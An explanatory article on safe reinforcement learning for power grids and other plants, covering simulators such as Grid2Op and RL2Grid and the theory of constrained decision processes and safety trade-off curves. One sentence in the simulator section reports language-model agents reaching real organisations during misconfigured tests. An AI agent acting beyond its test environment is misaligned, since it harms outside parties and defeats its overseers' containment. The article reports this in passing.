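# Safety and performance in high-stakes sequential decisions: what simplified simulators show

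## Why high-stakes control is studied in simplified simulators

In a sequential decision problem, each choice changes the choices that remain. Power grids, chemical plants and cooling systems pose such problems around the clock, and in many of them the setting that saves the most money also brings the equipment closest to a dangerous condition. Engineers and computer scientists are testing controllers that learn to make these decisions from experience. They do most of this work in stylised simulators, which are computer models simplified to the few features a study needs.

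The operator of a transmission grid, for example, has to keep each line within its thermal limit, the largest flow of power it can carry for long. The heat a line gives off is proportional to the square of its current, so a line at its limit gives off about 23 per cent more heat than the same line at 90 per cent. Heat makes the metal expand and the line sag. If it sags far enough, current can jump to the ground. In *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, a white paper for a competition on grid control, Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) name this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Protective equipment therefore disconnects a line that stays over its limit too long. The power then takes other paths and may overload other lines. A series of such disconnections is called a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout.

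The operator could avoid most of this by keeping ample spare capacity on every line, but that is expensive. Switching lines in or out, or rearranging connections inside a substation, can provide some relief at almost no cost. When that isn't enough, the operator has to redispatch, paying some power stations to produce less and others, often more expensive ones, to produce more. The last resort is to disconnect customers. An operator who lets a line run at 97 per cent of its limit may save the cost of a redispatch, but risks a jump in demand or a lightning strike elsewhere pushing the line over its limit. If the line trips, it stays out of service for a while, and the operator has to make every later decision with a weaker grid.

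Researchers describe this situation in terms of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The state is the condition of the network at one moment, including demand, generation and which lines are connected. An action is a change the operator can make, and physics and chance determine the next state. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. After each step the controller receives a reward, a number such as the negative of operating cost, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as one received now.

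A designer can include danger in the reward as a penalty, but must then decide how much money an overload is equivalent to. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, object that this leaves balancing performance and safety entirely to the designer. The alternative is to keep a separate number, the safety cost, which counts or measures violations of a safety requirement, and to set a safety limit d, the largest safety cost a policy may incur. A model in which the goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected safety cost within d is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

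*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of grid-control tasks, defines a safety cost for overloads. At every step, the cost rises by one for each line above its thermal limit and by one for each line that the protections have disconnected. A line that spends two steps over its limit and ten steps out of service therefore adds 12. The total over an episode has to stay under a chosen threshold. *RL2Grid* sets the threshold at zero for a failure to meet demand or a piece of the grid that breaks away from the rest.

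In tasks of this kind, a high reward typically comes with a higher safety cost, as Tomilin and colleagues observe of their own tasks. A policy that keeps the safety cost within a limit d therefore has to give up some reward. The trade-off curve, R(d), gives the best attainable reward at each limit.

### Why the learning happens in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. It starts with a poor policy, tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that seem to have led to higher rewards. It doesn't need equations for the system it controls, but it does need a great many attempts, partly because consequences arrive late. An overload on a power grid at six in the evening may result from a switching decision at noon, and only repetition can separate the effect of that decision from the effects of those made in between. Tomilin and colleagues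 trained each of their robot controllers for 500 million steps and repeated most experiments ten times. On a grid with one decision every five minutes, a single run of that length would last about 4,750 years.

Early in such a run, an untrained policy acts more or less at random, and on a physical grid its mistakes would cut off customers and wreck transformers. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues rule out interaction with the physical network during training. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found that researchers rarely let a controller learn on real equipment, and that the exceptions are mainly low-risk cases such as energy management in buildings. They also note that some methods designed to respect constraints still break them early in training, so using such a method does not remove the need for a simulator.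 The protection a simulator gives depends on how well its operators have isolated it. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its language-model agents had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests.

Even if the damage were acceptable, a controller would learn slowly on a real grid, because a well-run grid seldom gets into trouble and a policy cannot learn to handle situations it almost never encounters. In a simulator, the designer decides how often trouble occurs. The 14-node test network behind the first competition on grid control had no thermal limits, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), so the organisers had to invent them. They tightened the limits along one corridor until overloads occurred there about 3 per cent of the time when the controller did nothing. To make sure the task was hard but feasible,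 they also checked that a handful of simple expert strategies could together clear 85 per cent of the overloads. A later competition added an "opponent", a program that disconnects one of the most heavily loaded lines at random moments. A violation rate measured under such conditions reflects the designer's choices and is not an estimate of how often a real grid would fail.

Experiments also have to be repeatable. Repeating them many times is easy on a computer but hardly conceivable on a national grid, where a cold evening with a particular pattern of wind and demand occurs only once, so two controllers can't be compared under the same conditions. In the 2020 competition described in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers ran every entry through the same 24 week-long scenarios, which the participants had not seen, and scored each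 entry against a controller that took no action. Learning is also partly random, so two runs of the same algorithm can produce different policies. Tomilin and colleagues found that adding runs reduced the uncertainty in their averages, with most of the reduction coming from the first five.

Confidentiality is another reason, though less published evidence supports it. Detailed operating data could reveal a network's weak points or its customers' business. Marchesini and colleagues use realistic but synthetic data and urge that future releases of real data consider privacy. Some real data are public, though, and several suites of test tasks use national demand records.

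In a small enough simulator, unlike in a physical system, researchers can know the optimal policy. When a model has a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, standard algorithms compute this policy exactly, in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Researchers can then measure a learned policy's suboptimality gap, the difference between its reward and the best attainable reward at the same safety limit. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Twenty power lines, each either in or out of service, have about a million combinations, and 186 lines have around 10⁵⁶, without counting demand or weather.

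### From a few states to a full power-flow calculation

Simulators therefore vary widely in size, and the right size depends on the question. In a very small one, a researcher might model a power line as cool, hot or out of service and let the operator either push more power through it or hold back. Pushing earns more but sometimes puts a hot line out of service. Such a model has at most eight fixed policies, few enough to compare on paper. It includes linked decisions, chance and a conflict between reward and safety, which is enough to study many questions about the trade-off between reward and safety, even though it has no network and hardly any physics.

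A more complex simulator includes the network, where relieving one line puts more power on another. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) gives a worked example with five lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, one of which starts out overloaded. After the player's action, all five flows are within the limit, at about 45 to 83 megawatts. The reward for line usage is the negative sum of the squares of each flow as a fraction of its limit, which is −2.468 here. Squaring makes one heavily loaded line count for more than several moderately loaded ones.

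For larger networks, researchers often simplify the physics instead of the size. Real grids run on alternating current (AC), and the power that flows along a line depends on the voltages at its two ends and the angle between their oscillations. For a line without losses, the flow is P = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂)/x, where V is voltage, θ the phase angle and x the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Linearised power flow, also known as the direct-current or DC approximation, sets every voltage to its normal value and replaces the sine with the angle itself, so that P = (θ₁ − θ₂)/x. A computer can then solve the whole network as a set of linear equations. Replacing the sine introduces an error of about half a per cent at an angle of 10 degrees and nearly 5 per cent at 30. The approximation also ignores reactive power, the part of the alternating flow that sustains voltage. Kelly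 and colleagues judged the loss of accuracy small for the purposes of their competition, which was about overloaded lines, but it would matter a great deal in a study of voltage.

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear version for one of its tasks. Every half hour over a day, the controller decides which of 54 generators to run and how much power each should produce on a standard 118-node test network. The reward is negative operating cost, and separate safety metrics record overloaded lines and shortfalls in reserve capacity. The suite uses AC calculations for local distribution networks, where voltage is the main concern.

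### How Grid2Op works

Grid2Op is among the more detailed of these simulators. It is an open-source package from RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid, and much of the research on learned grid control uses it. Each episode runs through a prepared series of demand, generation and planned maintenance in five-minute steps. The 2020 competition used week-long episodes (2,016 steps), and Marchesini and colleagues use month-long ones.

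At each step the controller receives the flow on every line, the output of every generator, the demand at every node and the status of the equipment. It can test an action in a built-in simulation before committing to it, much as a human operator would, but it cannot foresee the next fault. It can then change the output of generators, within limits on how fast each can adjust, but this raises operating cost. Or it can change the topology (the pattern of connections) at almost no cost, by switching a line or moving elements between a substation's two busbars, the conductors to which everything in the substation connects.

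There are also many ways to rearrange a substation. Marchesini and colleagues give the number as 2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1 for a substation with L lines, G generators and D loads. Four lines, two generators and one load allow 55 rearrangements, and a single substation in their larger networks can have more than 65,000. The 2020 competition offered over 70,000 discrete actions in total, plus 40 continuous actions for generation.

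After the controller chooses an action, Grid2Op checks it against the rules, and a replaceable power-flow solver computes the new flows. The *Parameters* page of Grid2Op's documentation lists the default settings. A controller may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step. A line that has spent two steps above its thermal limit goes out of service for ten steps, or 50 minutes. A line goes out immediately if it exceeds a higher, "hard" threshold, which is 300 for a line with a thermal limit of 150 and a threshold factor of 2. Each loss shifts power onto other lines, which can cause a cascade. The episode ends early, in a "game over", if any consumer loses supply.

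Users can change all of these numbers, and a single setting turns off the automatic disconnections. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the 2021 competition tolerated an overload for about 15 minutes and then kept the line disconnected for hours. Two studies using Grid2Op may therefore define accidents differently and have their consequences last for different lengths of time, so a reader has to check the settings before comparing their safety results.

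Even this simulator leaves out parts of a real operator's job. In the competition version, the environment controls voltage and balances generation with demand, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

| Model | What it keeps | What it drops | Can anyone compute the best attainable reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few states | Linked decisions, chance, the conflict between reward and safety cost | The network and its physics | Yes, exactly |
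| A grid of a few lines | Rerouting of power after a switch or a failure | Realistic size, most equipment | Usually, by trying every option |
| Standard test network with linearised flow | Many generators and lines, line limits, demand that changes over the day | Voltage changes, reactive power, usually losses | Often, with optimisation software, if future demand is known |
| Grid2Op with AC flow | Non-linear flows, protections, cascades, maintenance, faults | Voltage control and balancing by the operator, real operating data, events shorter than a time step | Almost impossible, in the judgement of Marot and colleagues |

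Simulating more detail also takes more computing time. Pan and colleagues cite roughly 120,000 processor-hours for training and evaluating the baseline controllers in one extension of RL2Grid. Grid2Op has a faster, less precise DC mode, which its developers suggest for the early training of a controller.

### Plants, buildings and data centres

The same vocabulary applies with little change to other installations, such as process plants, where the controller decides how much of each material to send through which piece of equipment. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) includes a blending task like those refineries face, in which the controller buys raw streams, routes them through blenders and sells the product. Reward is revenue minus the expense of purchases and flows. The safety cost rises when a tank goes beyond its bounds or a blend misses its specification. A mixture's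 properties depend non-linearly on its proportions, so the linear shortcut that works well for power grids is not available here.

In buildings, the controller adjusts heating, cooling and batteries in response to prices and weather while keeping the rooms within a comfortable range. CityLearn is an established simulator of this task for groups of buildings.

Running a data centre poses a problem similar to the operator's with the hot line, because cooling uses electricity but a warmer server room leaves less margin when the workload jumps. In one task from Pan and colleagues, a controller runs a data centre with solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and a grid connection for a day, in five-minute steps. It schedules computing jobs and cooling along with the energy supply. The reward combines energy use, operating cost and carbon emissions, while power imbalance, overheated servers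 and unfinished work each have a separate safety cost.

Simulator designers disagree about whether a given harm should lower the reward or count as a safety cost. In the task that Ramanujam and colleagues built for scheduling power stations, unmet electricity demand lowers the reward, while in RL2Grid it adds to a safety cost with a limit of zero. A policy that occasionally fails to meet demand could therefore count as safe but low-reward in the first task and as a safety violation in RL2Grid. Trade-off curves from different suites are comparable only after checking what each safety cost includes.

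### How the test environments developed

One of the two lines of work that led to the present suites began in AI safety research with AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), a collection of small two-dimensional boards. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) instead used simulated robots that steer around hazards, and reported a safety cost alongside the reward. Safety-Gymnasium extended Safety Gym in 2023, and CRAX builds on both. These environments made it normal to report both numbers for every policy, but their tasks have little to do with industrial plants.

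The other line of work came from the power industry. RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 with the 14-node network and topology changes only. In 2020 the organisers moved to networks based on the 118-node test case and allowed changes to generation. The second competition of that year attracted over 300 participants, and Marot and colleagues counted more than 2,700 submissions in its main phase, compared with 200 to 300 in the whole of the first. The scoring combined safety and operating cost in a single number. An immediate blackout earned −100 points, matching the result of doing nothing earned 0, surviving to the end of the week earned 80, and the last 20 were for reducing operating cost further. This score is adequate for ranking competitors, but it does not show how much reward a stricter safety requirement would take away, because it fixes the trade-off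 between safety and cost in advance.

The suites of 2025 and 2026 combine the two lines of work. RL2Grid added explicit safety costs and limits to Grid2Op, which according to Marchesini and colleagues nobody had done for topology control. SafeOR-Gym did the same for nine planning and scheduling problems from operations research, including the blending task. PowerZooJax runs its five energy tasks entirely on graphics processors, so researchers can run far more repetitions. Grid2Op is still used alongside the newer suites. For example, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses it to study controllers whose recommendations a human operator can audit.

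## Theory: how the best attainable reward changes as the safety limit tightens

Some features of the trade-off curve R(d) are the same for every installation because they follow from the mathematics of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). If the safety limit applies to an expected total, loosening it never lowers the best attainable reward, and each equal step of tightening reduces that reward by at least as much as the step before. The second property may not hold for other kinds of limits, including many that matter to engineers.

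### The constrained problem

When a controller takes action a in state s, let r(s, a) be the reward, c(s, a) the safety cost, which is never negative, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the next state is s′. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. Let J_r(π) be the expected discounted total of reward under π and J_c(π) the expected discounted total of safety cost, both from a given distribution of starting states. The trade-off curve is then

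R(d) = max J_r(π), over all policies π with J_c(π) ≤ d.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy can be best from every starting state. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) point out in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that with a safety limit, the best policy generally depends on where the system starts, and that from some starting states there may be no policy that satisfies the limit. They therefore fix the starting distribution in advance. Tomilin and colleagues define the limit more strictly, requiring it to hold from every starting state.

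Power lines and cooling plants run without a natural end, so long-run hourly averages are often more convenient than discounted totals, though the two are closely related. In *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, Altman and Shwartz showed that the optimal value and policy for the average case can be obtained as limits of other problems of the same family. They also gave conditions under which the optimal value changes continuously with the discount factor.

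### A line that is either cool or hot

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. At the start of each hour a power line is either cool or hot, and the operator has these options:

| State | Action | Reward | Safety cost | Next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Normal | 6 | 0 | Cool |
| Cool | Push | 10 | 0 | Hot |
| Hot | Rest | 4 | 0 | Cool |
| Hot | Trim | 9 | 0.4 | Hot |
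| Hot | Push | 10 | 1 | Hot |

A controller that always takes the same action in the same state can follow one of six policies. Starting from a cool line, these lead to four different long-run results. Normal operation earns 6 an hour with no safety cost. Pushing when cool and resting when hot alternates between earning 10 and 4, so it averages 7, also with no safety cost. Pushing once and trimming from then on earns 9 with a safety cost of 0.4, and pushing all the time earns 10 with a safety cost of 1.

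Normal operation is therefore never worth choosing in the long run. An operator who looked only one hour ahead and tried to avoid a hot line would get a reward of 6, although 7 is attainable with the same level of safety.

The best rewards at limits of 0, 0.4 and 1 are thus 7, 9 and 10. At a limit of 0.2, no single policy that meets the limit earns more than 7, so the operator has to combine policies to do better.

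### Optimising over frequencies

Searching for the right combination by adjusting the policy's probabilities directly is awkward, because a controller that rests more often also changes how often the line is hot. Suppose the controller always pushes when the line is cool, and when the line is hot it rests with probability p and otherwise trims. The line is then hot for a share 1/(1 + p) of the hours, and the average safety cost is 0.4(1 − p)/(1 + p). Setting p to a half, midway between always resting and always trimming, gives a safety cost of about 0.13, only a third of the way from 0 to 0.4.

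The usual solution is to optimise over frequencies instead. Let x(s, a) be the share of all hours in which the system is in state s and the controller takes action a. Researchers call these shares an occupation measure. Reward and safety cost are both simple weighted sums of them, so the whole problem becomes a linear program: maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, the safety limit;
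- Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′, so that the system leaves each state as often as it enters it;
- Σ x(s, a) = 1, with no x(s, a) below zero.

In the discounted version, earlier hours have more weight and the balance condition includes the starting distribution, but the program is still linear.

For the power line, the balance condition requires the controller to push a cool line as often as it rests a hot one. With d = 0.2, the best solution is to spend a quarter of all hours pushing a cool line, a quarter resting a hot one and half trimming a hot one. The reward is 10/4 + 4/4 + 9/2 = 8, and the safety cost is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

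Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives the policy. The line is hot in three quarters of all hours, and the controller rests it in one quarter of all hours, so the probability of resting a hot line is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. At d = 0.2, the policy is therefore to push whenever the line is cool and, when it is hot, to rest with probability 1/3 and trim with probability 2/3.

For a finite CMDP with discounting, every solution of the program corresponds to a policy of this kind, and a policy with a longer memory cannot achieve a higher reward. Zadorojniy and Shwartz take both results from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. They add that their method carries over to long-run averages only under conditions on how the system returns to its states. The line shows why some condition is necessary. Spending half the hours on normal and half on trim satisfies all the balance equations, but neither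 action leads from one state to the other, so a policy can only approximate that split by switching between the states more and more rarely.

An operator who prefers not to randomize can get the same result by repeating a four-hour timetable of push, trim, trim, rest. This earns 32 per cycle, or 8 an hour, with an average safety cost of 0.2. The timetable requires the controller to remember how long the line has been hot, while the random policy needs only the current state.

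### Why the losses grow

Consider the best policy at a limit d₁ and the best policy at a looser limit d₂. Before starting, the operator tosses a biased coin, follows the d₁ policy with probability μ and the d₂ policy otherwise, and never switches. The expected reward is μR(d₁) + (1 − μ)R(d₂), and the expected safety cost is at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂. The best policy at that intermediate limit must do at least as well, so

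R(μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂) ≥ μR(d₁) + (1 − μ)R(d₂).

A function with this property is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes above the curve. The argument doesn't depend on the physics of the installation. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove the same inequality for continuous states and actions by averaging occupation measures instead of tossing a coin. R(d) also never decreases as d grows, because any policy that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) prove both properties for problems with several limits at once.

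| Safety limit d | Best reward R(d) | What the controller does when the line is hot | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | Always rests | 5 for loosening |
| 0.2 | 8 | Rests with probability 1/3, otherwise trims | 5 |
| 0.4 | 9 | Always trims | 5 for tightening, 5/3 for loosening |
| 0.7 | 9.5 | Trims or pushes with equal probability | 5/3 |
| 1 | 10 | Always pushes | 5/3 for tightening, 0 for loosening |

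Tightening the limit from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2 lowers the best attainable reward by a third of a unit in each of the first three steps and by a full unit in each of the last two. In a finite CMDP with one limit, the curve of best reward against the limit always consists of straight segments, and the corners belong to policies that don't randomise. Between two corners, according to Zadorojniy and Shwartz, there is an optimal policy that randomises in only one state, and adjusting that one probability keeps the policy optimal over a range of limits. For the line, the probability of resting is (0.4 − d)/(0.4 + d) for any limit d up to 0.4. With several limits, the policy has to randomise over at most as many extra actions as there are limits.

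Researchers can also use concavity to check trained controllers. Suppose that controllers trained for limits of 10, 20 and 30 meet them exactly and earn rewards of 5, 5.5 and 8. Choosing between the first and third with equal probability would earn an average of 6.5 with an expected safety cost of 20. Apart from measurement error, the middle controller therefore earns at least 1 less than the best attainable reward at its limit. Researchers can show this without knowing the optimal policy.

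### The two ends of the curve

The curve is flat once d exceeds the safety cost that the controller would incur with no limit. For the line this happens at 1, where the controller is already pushing every hour. Removing a limit of 1.5 would therefore leave the best policy unchanged. An experiment run only in this range can make it look as if safety limits don't reduce reward.

The other end is the lowest safety cost that any policy can achieve. No policy meets a limit below it, so theorists set R(d) to minus infinity there. For the line, this lowest cost is 0. But if the line starts hot and a heatwave makes resting impossible, trimming is the safest remaining option, and no policy meets a limit of 0.3. Ding and colleagues note that designers often have to set limits without knowing whether any policy can meet them. When a learning algorithm fails to meet a limit, the algorithm may be poor,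 or the limit may be impossible to meet. In a small model, solving the linear program shows whether any policy can meet the limit.

### The slope as a price

The slope of the curve is the shadow price of safety, the reward gained per unit that the limit is relaxed. For the line, it is (9 − 7)/0.4 = 5 below a limit of 0.4 and (10 − 9)/0.6 = 5/3 between 0.4 and 1. At the corner, where the limit is 0.4, any number between 5/3 and 5 is a valid shadow price. Economists interpret the multiplier on a scarce resource in the same way, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) applies this interpretation to long-run constrained decision problems.

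The slope of the trade-off curve at the current limit is a poor guide to the effect of large changes. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) proves that the straight line with this slope through the current point lies on or above the curve everywhere, so using the slope to estimate the reward lost by tightening the limit never gives too high a figure and often gives one that is too low. At a limit of 0.5 the slope is 5/3, which predicts that tightening to 0.3 will reduce the reward by 1/3. The actual reduction is 2/3, because the curve has a corner between the two limits and is steeper below it. The slope at 0.3 is 5, which gives an upper estimate of 1.

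An operator can also use the slope of the curve to choose a limit. In Ding and colleagues' method, the designer assigns a penalty to each relaxation of a requirement, then looks for the limit at which the marginal penalty equals the slope. If the operator of the line sets the penalty at 3 per unit of safety cost, the best limit is 0.4, because relaxing the limit gains 5 per unit up to that point and only 5/3 beyond it. If the marginal penalty rises as safety gets worse, the best limit can fall between corners. For example, a total penalty of 10d² has a marginal penalty of 20d, which equals 5 at a limit of 0.25.

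### The zero-duality-gap result

A designer can replace the limit with an adjustment to the reward, subtracting λ for each unit of safety cost above d and adding λ for each unit below it. The controller then maximises J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), an ordinary unconstrained problem in which λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum is at least R(d), because the adjustment never lowers the objective for a policy that satisfies the limit.

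At a limit of 0.2, the maximum for the power line is 8.4 when λ is 3, 8 when λ is 5 and 8.2 when λ is 6. The lowest of these upper bounds is the value of the dual problem, and the duality gap is the difference between that value and R(d). Here the gap is zero, and the λ that gives the lowest bound, 5, equals the shadow price.

For finite CMDPs, this follows from the theory of linear programming. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* extended the approach to undiscounted totals and showed that a pair of linear programs have no gap under appropriate conditions. Paternain and colleagues proved the result for continuous states and actions, provided that rewards and safety costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because reward is not a concave function of the policy's probabilities.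 They first show that R(d) is concave, then apply a standard theorem that concavity and Slater's condition together imply zero gap.

### Why a penalty weight may not pick out the right policy

Zero gap means that the right weight gives the right value of R(d). It doesn't mean that maximising reward with that weight gives a policy that satisfies the limit. With a weight of λ on safety cost, the alternatives for the power line score as follows:

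- pushing and resting in turn: 7
- trimming: 9 − 0.4λ
- pushing every hour: 10 − λ.

Trimming beats pushing every hour when the weight λ is above 5/3, and it beats alternating between pushing and resting when λ is below 5. Every weight between 5/3 and 5 therefore selects trimming, with a safety cost of 0.4. A designer who wants a safety cost of 0.2 and raises the weight from 2 to 3 and then to 4 will see no change. Just above 5, the safety cost drops straight to 0. At exactly 5, trimming and alternating tie, so the policy for a limit of 0.2 is among the best, but no fixed weight can single it out because every other mixture of the two is equally good at that weight.

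*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the weights are even less informative. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in a middle region. It can solve this problem by choosing among its permitted moves with equal probability. If the weights on time in the outer regions are both below 1, the robot returns to the middle whenever it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. When both weights equal 1, which solves the dual problem, every policy gets the same score.

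They trace the difficulty to randomisation. A problem without constraints always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, whereas a problem with constraints often needs one that does. If that randomised policy is among the best at the right weight, other policies must tie with it. This is compatible with a 2019 statement by some of the same researchers that the weighted and constrained problems trace the same trade-off curve, because that statement concerns the values on the curve rather than recovering a policy from a weight. Ding and colleagues cite the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that maximising one combined reward will satisfy each separate requirement.

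A mixture of policies can still solve the problem. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) relies on a classical theorem that, with a single limit, some optimal policy mixes two policies that don't randomise, each best for some weight. For the line at 0.2, the two policies are resting and trimming. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep adjusting the weight as the controller runs, which makes it alternate between policies and meet the limits over time.

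### Conditions under which the result fails

A duality gap can appear when the designer restricts the available policies. Suppose the operator of the line rules out both random choices and timetables. The best reward at a limit of 0.2 is then 7, but the dual value is still 8, so the gap is 1. The trade-off curve becomes a staircase with reward levels of 7, 9 and 10. Tightening the limit from 0.4 to 0.39 lowers the best reward from 9 to 7, where it stays as the limit tightens to 0.

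Neural networks also restrict the available policies, though usually less severely. Paternain and colleagues show that if a family of policies can match every policy's action probabilities to within ε, the dual value falls below R(d) by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). The constant grows with the shadow price, and with γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. They tested this in a small grid world where the short route to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge, and the policy had to avoid that bridge with 99 per cent probability. As they forced the policy to treat larger blocks of squares alike, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. They concede that most networks in use output only a distribution's mean, and sometimes its variance, so they can't represent every policy. For example, a bell curve over a continuous scale of line loading could not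 put a third of its probability on resting, two thirds on trimming and none in between.

Limits of zero, like some that Marchesini and colleagues set, violate Slater's condition, because no policy can have a safety cost below zero. In a finite model, a large enough weight still enforces the limit. For the power line, any weight above 5 selects a policy with no safety cost. In a continuous model, there may be no such weight. If a setting x between 0 and 1 gives a reward of √x and has a safety cost of x, then R(d) = √d. This curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the best setting is above zero for every finite weight.

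### Lowering a physical threshold

Tightening safety can also mean lowering a physical threshold, such as the rating of a line. This changes the safety cost, because some hours that used to count as safe now count as violations. If nothing else changes, the best attainable reward still can't rise, but concavity is no longer guaranteed.

Suppose, in a variant of the invented line, that trimming holds the hot line at 80 degrees, pushing holds it at 90, and all other actions keep it at 70 or below. The operator may never let the line exceed its rated temperature. The best reward is then 10 with a rating of 90, 9 with a rating from 80 to just under 90, and 7 with a rating from 70 to just under 80. At a rating of 85 the best reward is 9, below the 9.5 average of the rewards at 80 and 90, so the curve isn't concave. Choosing between the 80-degree and 90-degree policies by coin toss doesn't help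 here, because the line would still exceed 85 degrees some of the time.

The best attainable reward is again concave in the safety limit for dispatch problems where all the equations are linear and the operator can set every control to any value in its range. If two schedules are each acceptable at their own rating, averaging them also averages their flows, so the result is acceptable at the average of the two ratings. This argument doesn't cover the transmission task of Pan and colleagues, where the controller also switches generators on and off, because a generator can't be halfway between on and off.

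In Grid2Op, lowering a line's rating also changes when the protections disconnect it, which changes the transition probabilities. This creates a different CMDP with its own trade-off curve. The claim that a lower rating never helps must be checked separately, because disconnecting one line sometimes reduces the load on others.

### Stricter measures of risk

A designer can also change what the limit applies to while keeping d and the physical threshold the same. A limit on the expected total allows bad runs as long as good ones offset them. A limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the average over a chosen share of outcomes at the bad end, such as the worst 10 per cent of days. An almost-sure limit requires the total to stay within d with probability 1, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a separate problem.

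Another invented example, a one-off choice, shows how much this matters. For each day, the operator picks either a careful plan, with a reward of 7 and no safety cost, or a fast plan, with a reward of 10 and a safety cost of 10. The operator may choose at random, and the safety limit is 5.

| What the limit of 5 applies to | Largest permitted chance of the fast plan | Best expected reward | Best reward as the limit rises from 0 to 10 |
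|---|---|---|---|
| Expected safety cost | 50% | 8.5 | Straight line from 7 to 10 |
| Average of the worst 10% of days (CVaR) | 5% | 7.15 | Slow rise to almost 7.3, then a jump to 10 |
| Every day (almost sure) | 0% | 7 | Flat at 7, then a jump to 10 |

At the same limit d, a stricter measure never allows a higher reward. Only the expectation guarantees that the curve of best reward against d is concave. If the operator tosses a fair coin to choose between the plans, the expected safety cost is midway between theirs, but the worst 10 per cent of days all come from the fast plan, so the CVaR is 10. An almost-sure limit doesn't guarantee concavity either, because a mixture meets the limit only if every plan in it does.

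Limits on a probability are a partial exception. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the requirement that a system stay inside a safe region for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of leaving the region is the expectation of a quantity that is 1 if the system ever leaves and 0 otherwise. If the state records whether the system has left, the problem is an ordinary CMDP, and the best reward is concave in δ, though not necessarily in the size of the safe region.

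A limit on expected violations can guarantee such a probability, but the two aren't equivalent. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, the chance of any unsafe step is at most 1 per cent. But a system that leaves the safe region in only 1 per cent of runs, and stays out for 50 steps each time, has an expected count of 0.5. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces limits on probabilities with a requirement on the average probability of being safe over all steps, which standard learning methods can handle. It then tightens that requirement, because an average of 99 per cent over 100 steps would permit one step that is certain to be unsafe.

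A limit on expected damage can also hide large differences between runs. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. Under a strict limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Under an expected limit of 5, going left with probability 5/6 at every step is also optimal and has the same expected reward, but about one run in six has no damage and about 13 per cent of runs have more than 10 units.

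A policy that must stay within the safety limit in every run has to track how much of its safety budget is left. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, so that the controller can become more careful as the budget runs out. Over an infinitely long run, the difference between limiting the cost of every run and limiting the average across runs may disappear. For example, if the power-line controller makes a fresh random choice in every hot hour, its average safety cost settles at 0.2 in practically every run. The difference remains if the controller tosses a single coin at the start, because the average is then 0 in half the runs and 0.4 in the other half.

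The strictest form applies the limit d to each step separately. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates it with extremely safety-critical uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare. With an hourly limit of 0.2, the operator of the invented line can never trim, because an hour of trimming has a safety cost of 0.4. The best reward falls from 8 to 7 and stays at 7 until the hourly limit is raised to 0.4, when it jumps to 9.

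Marchesini and colleagues think limits at every step describe safety on a power grid better than limits on a total, since flows and generator outputs have to stay within bounds at each moment. They note that limits on a total are often easier to build into existing learning methods. The two kinds of limit are equivalent when the limit is zero. Safety costs are never negative, so if their expected total is zero, every step has a safety cost of zero with probability 1.

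## How learning algorithms are trained to stay within a limit

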